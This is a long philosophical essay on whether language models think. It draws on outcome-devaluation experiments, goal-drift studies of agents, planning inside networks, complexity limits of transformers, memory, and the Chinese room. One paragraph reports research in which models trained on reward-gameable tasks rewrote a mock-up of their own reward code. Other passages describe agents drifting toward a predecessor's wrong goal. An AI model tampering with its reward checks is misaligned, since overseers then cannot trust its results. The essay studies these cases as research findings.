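Reasoning can end in an action as well as a belief. Boghossian concluded that the streets were wet and chose his shoes accordingly, presumably because he wanted dry feet. Some people think that using what one knows to get what one wants is the mark of a thinker. In 1890, the psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card is in the way, the filings press against it and stay there, whereas Romeo will climb a wall or find another way round it to reach Juliet.

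Psychologists who study animal learning call an action goal-directed if the animal does it because it expects a certain result and wants that result. This is a simple pairing of belief and desire. They call an action a habit if a familiar situation triggers it, whether or not the animal still wants the result.

### A rat that has gone off its food

A goal-directed rat and a rat with a habit may press a lever equally fast. To tell them apart, psychologists use *outcome devaluation*, which Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains. It has three stages:

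1. A rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats some pellets and then gets an injection that makes it sick, so it comes to dislike them. Other rats get the same pellets and the same injection on different days, and go on liking the pellets.
3. Both groups get the lever back, but it no longer delivers anything.

The lever must deliver no pellets in the last stage, because otherwise a rat could learn from scratch that pressing now brings something nasty. Without pellets, the rat can only combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are disgusting. If it presses less than rats that still like pellets, it was pressing to get them, and if it presses just as much, it was pressing out of habit.

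Rats that keep pressing a lever out of habit do dislike the food. In the experiment reported in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, the rats kept pressing the lever but visited the food tray less often, so their dislike of the pellets affected only their visits to the tray.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes the difference in terms of what each kind of control keeps track of. Goal-directed control keeps the value of each outcome separate from the chance that an action will produce it, and combines them when it is time to act:

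value of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × value of the outcome.

Suppose a press brings a pellet one time in ten, and a pellet is worth 10 to the rat. A press is then worth 1. If the pellet's value drops to −5, goal-directed control immediately lowers the value of a press to −0.5. Habitual control stores only the 1, which doesn't change until the rat presses again and gets a worse result than expected.

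Practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit, but other conditions matter too. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded lever presses can be enough to form a habit in the usual set-up. When the lever worked only during a short tone, rats' pressing was still goal-directed after more than 1,000. They formed a habit if every tone brought a reward, but not if only half did. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once its result becomes predictable.

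People have habits too, such as setting off for the office on a day off, so a fair criterion can require only that a thinker be *able* to act for goals. It also shouldn't require that the ability work perfectly. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can think, but when Claire Gillan and colleagues told them that some rewards in a game had become worthless, they kept responding for those rewards more often than healthy volunteers did.

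### The same test for a language model agent

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation test for language model agents but have not run it. In a simple version, a user might ask an agent for a report on rents in Oslo and Bergen, with each city's rents on a separate website. After the agent has looked up 40 addresses on each site, the user writes, "We've dropped Oslo from the report." If the agent is pursuing a goal, it should stop visiting the Oslo website and carry on with the Bergen one.

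The message must not mention the website, because an agent could obey "stop using the first site" without connecting its visits to their purpose. Nobody should comment on what the agent does next, for the same reason that the rat's lever must deliver nothing. Experimenters can copy the agent exactly, which they can't do with a rat, and should send the copy an equally long message about the report's font to check that the interruption alone doesn't change its behaviour.

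Such an agent might have a habit because its record of 40 visits makes a forty-first the most likely continuation of the text, or because training built the routine into its weights. Researchers could vary the number of visits to test for the first, and the amount of training to test for the second. Schulz and Scheuber warn that language models, unlike rats, are trained on text about goals and habits, so they may reproduce what people are supposed to do in such experiments. To rule this out, researchers would need to intervene on the agent's internal activity, for instance by silencing whatever links a familiar situation directly to an action.

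Nobody seems to have run the whole test, but some experiments come close. Schulz and Scheuber cite one in which GPT-3 made a series of choices between two options. Each option usually led to its own second stage, where there might be a reward, but occasionally led to the other option's second stage. Suppose choosing option A leads to B's second stage and a reward. An agent acting from habit will choose A again because a reward followed it, while an agent that plans will choose B because B leads to that stage more reliably. GPT-3 showed signs of planning in this sense.

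In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the closest match to the rat experiment, although they don't present it as a devaluation test. They took agents that were partway through tasks in a simulated household, science laboratory or online shop, and changed only the task, replacing it with one for which the recorded next step was wrong. For example, an agent on a product page might have been about to choose blue when the new task called for red.

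Seven open models repeated the unsuitable step in at most 10% of their responses. Liu and colleagues then trained the models on recorded examples of successful work, much as experimenters overtrain a rat. The share of unsuitable steps rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and setting. The biggest rise was from 6% to 55%, for Ministral-8B in the household setting. Another model, trained to restate its task before acting, correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe but then put one in a drawer.

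These results suggest that language models can act to achieve goals and that some kinds of training weaken this ability. The comparison with the rats isn't exact, since the models saw only the new task and weren't told that an old one was no longer worth doing. The models were also small, but the same researchers found a related problem in GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model. When they replaced the task description with "xxxx" and allowed the model to ask what it was meant to do, it carried on without asking in 95% of its responses in the online shop.

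A model that carries on without a stated task isn't necessarily acting out of habit, because it may have guessed the goal. One model noted that it had no stated goal, reasoned that it must have clicked on grey curtains for a reason, and bought them. Most people would check before spending someone else's money, but people who forget why they walked into a kitchen may also look for clues in what they were just doing.

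In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated investment fund. For 15 rounds the agents had to maximise profit. The researchers then edited the agents' original instructions, without announcing it, to make the goal minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently pursued profit instead, while a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually switched.

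In a related experiment, models took over a fund from a weaker model that had pursued the wrong goal. Most identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the shares they had inherited. So an agent can state its goal correctly without applying it to everything it does.

Models can also adopt goals that the user has rejected. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found that if a user suggests a change and then decides against it, the mention alone can disrupt the model's work. Unlike a habit, this fault is a response to something new, but it also shows a poor grasp of what the user currently wants.

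People also have trouble giving up goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task (2026)* describes a game in which players fill a net with one kind of sea animal. Switching to another kind empties the net but is often worth it. Earlier research found that people tend to stick with their first choice for too long, and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much as people did. Overall, the evidence doesn't support a clear division in which people act for goals and language models act only out of habit.

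### Planning inside models

Romeo has to think further ahead than a rat at a lever, because he needs a ladder before he can climb the wall. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have had some of this forethought. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave it the first line of a couplet, ending with "grab it", and found that patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the rhyming line.

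When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending with "green", although this no longer rhymed. This is something like a devaluation test inside the network, because the researchers changed the model's goal and the model wrote different words to reach the new one.

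Millière and Buckner cite related findings. Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a chess-playing transformer that, unlike ordinary chess programs, does not try out moves. They could identify the best move two turns ahead from its activity, and interfering with that information made its play worse. Other researchers found signs of look-ahead in language models playing text-based games. Zhichen Dong and colleagues used probes to predict features of a model's whole answer, such as its length, before the model began writing it. They did not intervene on those features, so their result is weaker evidence of planning than the couplet experiment.

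In later work on the Qwen3 models, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen asked whether a planned word also shapes the words before it. For instance, a model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" rather than "a" just before it. They found that larger models were better at this. In couplets, the models often chose a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned the rest of the line around it. So models do seem to plan within a forward pass, but only a short way ahead. For anything longer, they rely on written plans, as people often do.

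### Agents by degrees

Some philosophers approach the subject by asking what makes something an agent. In *The Agency in Language Agents*, Patrick Butlin says an agent must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value a step has because of what it leads to later. According to the course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin also requires the system to have learned this sensitivity. A satnav finds a new route as soon as the driver changes the destination, so it passes a kind of devaluation test. But it isn't an agent on this account, because its designers supplied all its knowledge of how to reach a goal.

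Butlin applies this account to four kinds of system:

- A language model with no training beyond predicting text is a borderline case. It depends on how systematically the model learns from what it reads in a conversation.
- A chatbot trained on human ratings qualifies, with the reservation that its training rewards single replies and not whole conversations.
- The "generative agents" that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 qualify. These were 25 characters in a simulated town, run by a language model that kept a record of each one's memories and goals. One of them, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited other characters and collected their suggestions.
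- Reflexion, a system that reviews its own failed attempts and writes down lessons for the next one, is the clearest case.

Dung prefers to treat agency as having five dimensions, so a system can have more agency in some respects and less in others.

| Dimension | What it involves | Dung's examples of a minimal degree |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations | All living things, chess programs |
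| Autonomy | Starting to act unprompted, learning about the world | All animals, some game-playing programs |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone's help | All animals, some robots |
| Planning | Taking steps for the sake of later results | Scrub jays, programs that learn by reward |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that one can reflect on | Humans, perhaps some other animals |

Dung rated ChatGPT low on autonomy, because it waits for a prompt, and on efficacy, because it only produced text. An agent that can edit files and place orders has much more efficacy. But efficacy is a poor guide to thought. Dung notes that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have little efficacy but are high on every other dimension.

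Neither account defines thought, and agency alone would be too loose a definition. A small program that learns a video game by trial and error is sensitive to instrumental value, but it doesn't think. Part of what it lacks is range. Romeo could use the same intelligence to escape from Verona or settle a quarrel, while the program can only play its game.

### Flexibility in real work

One way to measure range is to give agents many kinds of real work. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

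The research group Epoch AI got a less favourable result that month when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. It reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

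The models' weaknesses are more informative than their scores. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Someone trying to write a good report has a reason to look for flaws in the first draft, so a model that settles for its first draft may be pursuing that goal only weakly.

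*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents (2026)* warns that an agent may instead fail because it lacks the ability to reach a goal it is pursuing. A model that can't tell good research from mediocre research will stop too early even if its goal is to do well. Many people would also fall short of Epoch's standard, and many of them overrate their own drafts.

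Scoring 41.3% on such varied projects takes far more range than any video-game program has. If the criterion is flexible pursuit of goals, at a level that people with ordinary abilities meet, the best agents now meet it to a considerable degree.

### Whose goals are they?

A critic could accept all this and still object that the goals aren't the model's own. The article on Science and Culture quotes Suri and McClelland's view that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own". They say the goals that organise these systems' behaviour belong largely to the designers, who choose the training data and the rewards. People, by contrast, have brain systems that let goals shape their planning and reasoning, sometimes for a decade or more.

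People didn't choose their basic goals either. Hunger and an interest in other people's approval came from evolution, and much of the rest came from upbringing. A goal can be a person's own even if someone else instilled it on purpose, so it isn't enough for a critic to point out that a company has purposes and evolution doesn't. For example, a daughter's love of the violin is her own even if her parents raised her to love it because they wanted a musician in the family.

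Models also don't always end up with the goals their designers intended. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks where the models could get the reward without doing the work. In rare cases, some of the models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward, though nobody had given them that goal. So the origin of a goal doesn't seem to determine whose goal it is, unless, as some philosophers hold, only a living thing that has to keep itself alive can have goals.

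Stability of goals is a more promising difference between people and models. Most of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested kept to their goal for 30 rounds while messages urged them to abandon it. Yet several of the same models drifted when they took over from a weaker model that had already given in. A person who replaces a bad manager doesn't usually adopt the manager's aims just by reading the files. But some tendencies of models are quite stable. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) found that agents told to "do what you want" showed different tendencies depending on the model, and that these stayed the same from run to run.

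Butlin's account of desire suggests looking at how a system's goals fit together. It draws on an example by the philosopher Warren Quinn, whose Radioman turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want music or news, and he sees nothing good about a radio's being on. Radioman acts on a goal, but it seems wrong to say that he wants anything from it. Butlin concludes that a desire has to do more than cause suitable actions, and proposes two conditions:

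- The system uses the goal in practical reasoning, meaning reasoning that succeeds or fails by whether it finds actions that serve the goal.
- The system acquires and revises its goals in ways that tend to make them coherent, as when frustration leads someone to give up one of two ambitions that conflict.

It is an open question whether language models do the reasoning that the first condition requires, or only imitate people who do. Park's characters fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals, and the characters reflect on their memories but never on whether to keep those goals.

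Radioman gives these conditions some support independent of language models, since Quinn invented the example in 1993. But it supports a requirement that goals be connected *now* more strongly than a requirement about their history. If someone woke from a coma with new ambitions that fitted together well, and pursued them for years, it would be odd to deny that they wanted to achieve them.

By the standard of present connection, models fall somewhere between Radioman and a person. An agent that switches its goal from profit to emissions as soon as its instructions change doesn't seem to have cared about profit. An employee might do the same, though, because both goals serve the further aim of doing the job. Training plausibly gives a model a lasting aim of this kind, to be helpful, and others, such as avoiding harm, that can outweigh a user's request. Its goals are more integrated than Radioman's,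 but much less than those of a person, whose work, friendships and health constantly compete for time and have to be reconciled.

Integration may therefore be a real difference between people and current models, but it bears more on whether models want anything than on whether they think. A conscript ordered to get a lorry across a river has to think about how to do it, even if the goal is entirely the army's and the conscript cares nothing for the war.

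## Memory, feedback loops and thinking without a prompt

In 2023, Chalmers thought that language models lacked stable goals, recurrence (feedback loops), genuine memory and internally driven thought, among other things. He accepted that these gaps might be good reasons to deny that the models of the time could think, though he expected engineers to close many of them within a decade or two. The last three depend on how people build and run transformers, so some claims about them hold for any transformer, whatever its training.

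### A fixed number of steps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, each hiding a different object, and someone reads out a long list of instructions such as "swap the second cup with the fourth". A person can keep track by remembering the current arrangement and updating it after each swap. This takes very little memory, because there are only 120 possible arrangements (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), but it takes one step per swap.

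A forward pass can't take more sequential steps for a longer list of swaps. In a model with 80 layers, every token goes through 80 layers, whether the text contains ten swaps or ten thousand. A longer text only adds calculations that run in parallel.

The swaps do allow a shortcut. We can combine each instruction with its neighbour into a single rearrangement, combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps then takes ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a list of n swaps takes about log₂ n. The number of rounds is far smaller than n, but it still grows with the list, while the number of layers stays fixed.

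Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, describe such limits with circuits made of simple switches called gates. Two classes of problem matter here:

- **TC⁰** contains problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates check whether most of their inputs are on.
- **NC¹** contains problems that circuits can solve if each gate takes at most two inputs and the number of layers can grow in proportion to log n.

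In both classes, the number of gates can grow only as fast as some fixed power of n. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer's forward pass stays within TC⁰. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other state-tracking problem in NC¹ can be turned into it. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer can do the task in one pass for lists of every length.

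With four objects or fewer, the task splits into simpler counting tasks that a fixed number of layers can handle. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) compares the task to working out who an ordinary phrase like "the child of the enemy of Ann" refers to, where each step leads from one person to another.

The limit applies to lists of unlimited length, so it is less severe in practice than it sounds. If a network needed two layers for each round of pairing, 80 layers would in principle be enough for 2⁴⁰ swaps, or about a trillion. Trained transformers handle far fewer. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) reports that a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back in at each step, learned the task for lists of any length with a single layer.

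### Do the assumptions still hold?

By the summer of 2026, nobody had proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls the claim that they differ a standard conjecture and builds on it. Proofs that circuits can't do something are notoriously hard to find. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed such an argument in a long OpenAI preprint from November 2026. By their analysis, it shows that circuits need at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive a, to tell whether a list contains a repeated item. For problems like this one, earlier proofs about general circuits had shown only that they need some fixed multiple of n gates.

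In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the new method's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). This result doesn't bear directly on TC⁰ and NC¹, but it is a reason not to treat a conjecture as settled just because most experts believe it.

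If the two classes were the same, the proof about five objects would fail. Transformers might still be unable to do the task, because a forward pass may be able to compute only some of the functions in TC⁰, or because training may never produce a model that does it.

One version of the limit can be proved without relying on a conjecture. The TC⁰ result allows the numbers inside the network to have more digits as the text gets longer, but real models store each number in a fixed number of bits. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) places such models in a weaker class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no gates for checking a majority. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that these circuits can't tell whether the number of ones in a long list is odd or even. Any system that can track the cups can do this, because if every instruction either swaps the first two cups or leaves them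 alone, the final arrangement shows whether the number of swaps was odd.

### Writing as a feedback loop

If a model writes down the arrangement after each swap and reads it back, it has to handle only one swap per pass. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that one or two layers are then enough for a list of any length.

He and colleagues tested this with small transformers and lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. They used only the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps, so a guess has a 1 in 60 chance of being right. Models trained to write a chain of thought gave the right answer at every length. When the researchers erased the chain before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Only models that wrote one step per instruction solved the task.

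The same researchers erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on those problems, and a model that has learned to answer after a chain may fail without one even on problems it could solve in a single pass. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain didn't lower accuracy, but their order could still have mattered while the model was writing them. A finished chain usually contains the answer, so the last pass only has to copy it.

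Their theorems don't require the chain to make sense to a human reader. This may help explain why some models do well after training on nonsensical chains. Text that looks like nonsense to us could still carry the information the next pass needs.

A critic could object that this loop is too narrow to compare with the brain's. Only the chosen token goes back to the bottom layer, and if there are 100,000 possible tokens, it carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). The keys and values from earlier tokens carry much more, but only upwards. The loops in the cortex link huge numbers of neurons and don't have to go through words. However, engineers can widen the model's loop by running the same layers several times and feeding the vectors back in. Width also doesn't seem to decide the matter, since someone doing long multiplication on paper passes along one digit at a time.

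Brains need time for feedback too. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond to another, so a brain can fit only about a hundred steps into half a second, and nobody can tell at a glance where the objects end up after 50 swaps. A single forward pass is more like a glance than like a minute's thought. If working something out requires a loop, people meet the requirement when they have time, and models meet it when they can write. The requirement can't be a full definition of thought, since a toilet cistern uses feedback to stop filling. (Whether *consciousness* needs feedback is a separate dispute.)

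### A proof that language models can't think

Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, offer a proof that applies to models with any number of layers. They begin with a user who asks a chatbot to pick rock, paper or scissors and keep the choice secret. The chatbot replies that it has picked one. If that is true, something inside the model should already favour, say, paper. They define a thought as hidden information of this kind that influences the output and that the visible input doesn't determine. The second condition is meant to separate thoughts from things like reflexes, muscle memory and character traits.

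Let X be the text so far, S the network's internal state and Y its next output. The amount that S tells us about Y, beyond what X already tells us, is

I(S; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | S, X),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The network computes S from X alone, so anyone who knew X and the weights could work out S. Learning S therefore removes no further uncertainty, the two terms are equal, and I is zero. By the definition, the network has no thoughts. The program does choose tokens at random, but only after the network has finished its work.

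Jahrens and Martinetz add that training pushes a model to predict what people in general would say next, so it spreads its probability over all three options and never settles on one. They sampled three continuations of a conversation in which ChatGPT had already said its choice was made, and got conflicting choices.

The proof is valid, so its conclusion depends on the definition, which excludes plain cases of thinking and includes a machine that doesn't think. Suppose Ana multiplies 17 by 23 in her head, getting 340, then 51, then 391. If she always does it this way, the question determines the hidden 340, so under the definition it isn't a thought. It would be one if she picked her method at random. A music player on shuffle that has already selected the next song also meets the definition, because the selection is hidden, affects what the player will play, and wasn't determined by any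 button press.

Jahrens and Martinetz give no evidence that brains meet their definition, and whether brains do depends on what counts as input. If only the conversation counts, a person's choice of paper may well depend on something else, such as a game last week. But then a model with stored notes that the user can't see would also qualify. If the input includes everything that has affected the person, people have thoughts only if their brains are partly random. Brains are noisy, and synapses often fail to pass on a signal. Still, if scientists found that this noise had hidden causes, nobody would conclude that people had never had a thought. The contrast with reflexes gives the condition some support that doesn't depend on transformers, but there are better ways to draw that contrast, such as that a blink doesn't respond to reasons, whether or not it is predictable.

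The example raises a fair question about whether a model can make a decision without revealing it to the user. Jahrens and Martinetz accept that a hidden chain of thought solves this, since the model can write "paper" where the user won't see it. They still object that the decision has to be in words, and they say that only experiments can show whether this hinders abstract thinking. They propose giving the network a random vector at the start of each conversation and training it to make choices that fit that vector. This might well make the model better at rock, paper, scissors, but it would be odd if a random vector made the difference between thinking and not thinking.

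### Memory that lasts

Other critics say that a system with fixed weights can't think because nothing that happens to it leaves a lasting trace. The best-known test case for this idea is Henry Molaison (patient H.M.). In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon treating his epilepsy removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. He lived for another 55 years and formed almost no new conscious memories.

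The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked H.M. to remember the number 584. Fifteen minutes later he still remembered it, and he explained that he only had to remember the 8. The digits add up to 17, taking away 8 leaves 9, and 9 splits into 5 and 4. Soon after the conversation moved on, he forgot both the number and the request. He had obviously been thinking, so thought can't require the ability to form lasting conscious memories.

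A chatbot's memory is similar to H.M.'s. It has knowledge from before a certain date and access to the recent past, but it can't form lasting memories of anything new. It can hold much more of the recent past than H.M. could, since many models can take in a whole book at once.

The comparison leaves out H.M.'s first 27 years, when his memory worked normally. If he could think afterward only because he had learned so much by then, that would support requiring a thinker to have learned in the past, but not to keep learning. A model has also learned a great deal before anyone talks to it, so it would meet the requirement of past learning.

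It also leaves out what H.M. could still learn. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he thought he had never done the task before. He could also sketch the floor plan of a house he had moved to after the operation. His brain was still changing, so he is not an example of a thinker with fixed weights.

Nobody knows whether a person could think if every connection in their brain were frozen. Brief changes in the connections may help people hold things in mind for a few seconds. If so, freezing them might stop thought. But the closest match for these changes in a model would be the keys and values, which change as it reads. H.M.'s trick for remembering 584 depended on holding a few digits in mind, and it would have worked just as well if he had learned nothing from it.

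Developers keep weights fixed partly because new learning tends to overwrite old learning in a neural network. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to numbers and then to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one. In 1995, McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains avoid this because the hippocampus records events quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns from the replays slowly. On this theory, a language model is rather like a cortex without a hippocampus.

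Some experimental models learn while in use. Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google described at the end of 2024, has a memory module whose weights change as it reads, and change most when the text is surprising. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write study notes on a passage and then train itself on them. Its accuracy at answering questions about the passage without seeing it rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

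Most agents instead save notes in a file and read them later. This gives them nearly the opposite of H.M.'s problem. He could get better at a skill but couldn't remember practising it. An agent can look up every mistake it has made, but it becomes less likely to make another only by rereading its own advice. That makes such agents poor at learning on the job, but someone who can't improve with practice can still think about the problem in front of them. A critic who objects only to fixed weights should have no objection to the models from Google and MIT, even though they are clumsy.

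### Thinking when nobody asks

In 2009, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued that a conceptual thinker must be able to recombine its concepts and to have many of its thoughts when it isn't confronted with the things they are about. If a frog represents flies only when something small and dark darts past, it may just be reacting. A creature that can think about flies in their absence can use the thought to make plans.

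Camp's requirement concerns what a thought is about, not what set it off. Ana met it when she thought about stairs she couldn't see while walking to the car, and she would have met it even if someone had asked her about them. Language models seem to meet it too. If someone asks in July where to plant a fig tree, a model may bring up winter frost. This seems to hold even if a model's stimuli are words, as a critic could say, because the question contained the word "fig" but not "frost". The word "rabbit" was also absent when Claude 3.5 Haiku began to plan its rhyme.

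A stricter requirement is that a thinker must sometimes think without a prompt. People often do this when their minds wander. In 2010, the psychologists Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert contacted 2,250 adults at random moments and found that their minds were wandering 47% of the time. A brain at rest also uses almost as much energy as one doing a hard task. A language model, by contrast, does no computation between forward passes.

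This idleness comes mostly from how people run the model. A program can call the model every minute and feed its last output back in, without changing its weights. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #191*, mentions several "proactive" agents on offer in October 2026, including Claude Duet, Muse and Dot. The timer that starts such an agent is similar to the brainstem cells that keep the cortex awake. Nobody says that those cells prompt our thoughts, so it isn't clear that the timer should count as a prompt.

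A more important difference may be what a model does when it has no task. In 2025, Anthropic had pairs of copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without a task. The conversations nearly always turned to consciousness, and many went on to exchanges of thanks and spiritual remarks. Ana's mind went from a sofa to a cousin's wedding by drawing on her own life. A model with an empty context can draw only on what it shares with every other copy, though an agent with months of records has more to draw on.

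Even so, a definition of thought that requires spontaneity is too strict. Starting in the 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage deep in the brain who would sit for hours doing nothing and, when asked, said that their minds had been blank. But when someone gave them a question or a problem, they could think it through and answer it, and some did well on intelligence tests.

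## Consciousness and life as requirements

Laplane's patients said their minds had been blank, but they were awake and presumably aware of working on a problem once someone gave them one. A language model may never be aware of anything, and many people say it can't think for that reason. Others say it can't think because it isn't alive. Neither requirement was invented to exclude chatbots, since philosophers defended both decades before anyone built a large language model.

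### The Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in strings of symbols, and the rulebook tells him which strings to pass back. Without his knowing it, the strings coming in are questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle says that he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. He later put the argument in steps:

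1. A program handles symbols only by their shape.
2. Thoughts have meaning.
3. Handling symbols by their shape isn't enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program isn't enough for thought.

Searle could in principle work out a language model's replies by hand as well. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token (a word or piece of a word), so at one operation a second he would take more than 4,400 years to produce a single token. Critics such as Daniel Dennett think we shouldn't trust our reaction to the story, because we picture a man leafing through a book, which is nothing like the process we are supposed to be judging.

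The best-known objection is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man, who is only one part of it, doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But the memorised program might support a second thinker. The man will say Denver if someone asks him in English where he grew up, but if the question is in Chinese, he may answer "Shanghai" without knowing what he has said. The two sets of answers draw on separate information, which is some reason to suspect a second mind, though Searle found that idea absurd.

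Paul and Patricia Churchland disputed the third step in 1990. They imagined a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that electromagnetic waves can't be enough for light. He is wrong, because his waves oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Similarly, our failure to find any understanding in Searle's room doesn't prove that there is none, though the analogy gives us no reason to think there is any.

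Searle regarded the brain as a machine, and he thought that an artificial system with the same causal powers could think too. He argued that a program alone doesn't supply those powers, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulation of addition does add, so we need to know whether thinking is more like rain or more like addition. Unless someone specifies which causal powers matter, the requirement is not much more informative than defining thinking as what neurons do.

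### Thoughts that could become conscious

Searle's later work is more specific. In 1990, he argued that a state of the brain is mental only if it is conscious or could in principle become so. Ana's belief that Lisbon is in Portugal qualifies while she sleeps, because she can bring it to mind. The fatty coating on her nerve fibres affects how she thinks, but it could never be one of her thoughts. In outline, the argument is:

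1. Every thought presents its object in some particular way. Wanting water is different from wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff.
2. Facts about behaviour and neurons can't settle which way a thought presents its object.
3. While a belief is unconscious, nothing exists of it except facts about neurons.
4. So an unconscious belief presents its object in a particular way only because it can cause a conscious thought that does.

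The second step is doubtful. Someone who has never studied chemistry will reach for a bottle labelled "water" and ignore one labelled "H₂O". Different internal states presumably produce these reactions, and a scientist might find them and switch them. Searle would answer that the scientist has found only two causes of behaviour, and that neither presents water in any way until it reaches consciousness. To defend that answer, he needs a reason to think that only consciousness can present water in a particular way.

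The phrase "in principle" also makes the requirement hard to apply. Searle allows that repression or brain damage may permanently keep a belief out of consciousness, so it is unclear what evidence would show that some other state could not have become conscious even in principle.

### Does experience give thoughts their meaning?

Some philosophers hold that the basic way for a mental state to be about something is through felt experience, a view called *phenomenal intentionality*. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended it in 2002. If they are right, a system with no experiences has no thoughts of its own, even if it uses language well.

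One argument for the view is that understanding feels like something. Galen Strawson imagines Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listening to the news in French. Both men hear the same sounds, but their experiences are very different. This makes it plausible that there is an experience of understanding. It doesn't show that the experience makes the words meaningful to Jacques, since he may have the experience *because* he understands them.

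A second argument starts from an example by Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "attached rabbit parts", which are present whenever a rabbit is. Quine concluded that no evidence from behaviour could settle which meaning is right. Yet when we think about a rabbit, we seem to know that we mean the animal. Horgan and George Graham argue that experience must determine what we mean, because nothing else could. Their proposal would also solve the problem that patterns of firing, like a model's vectors, can be interpreted in endlessly many ways.

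But it is hard to see how an experience could do this. A mental picture of a rabbit is equally a picture of attached rabbit parts. Defenders can say that thinking "rabbit" has its own feel, separate from any picture, but many people who look for such a feel don't find it.

Unconscious beliefs are also a difficulty, because Ana's belief about Lisbon does not feel like anything while she is asleep. Strawson accepts that unconscious states have no real content, but Uriah Kriegel says they have content in a secondary way, because an ideal interpreter would attribute it to them. Such an interpreter might also attribute content to a language model's states. To exclude models, a defender must add that secondary content counts as thought only in a creature that also has experiences.

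### How much thinking happens unconsciously?

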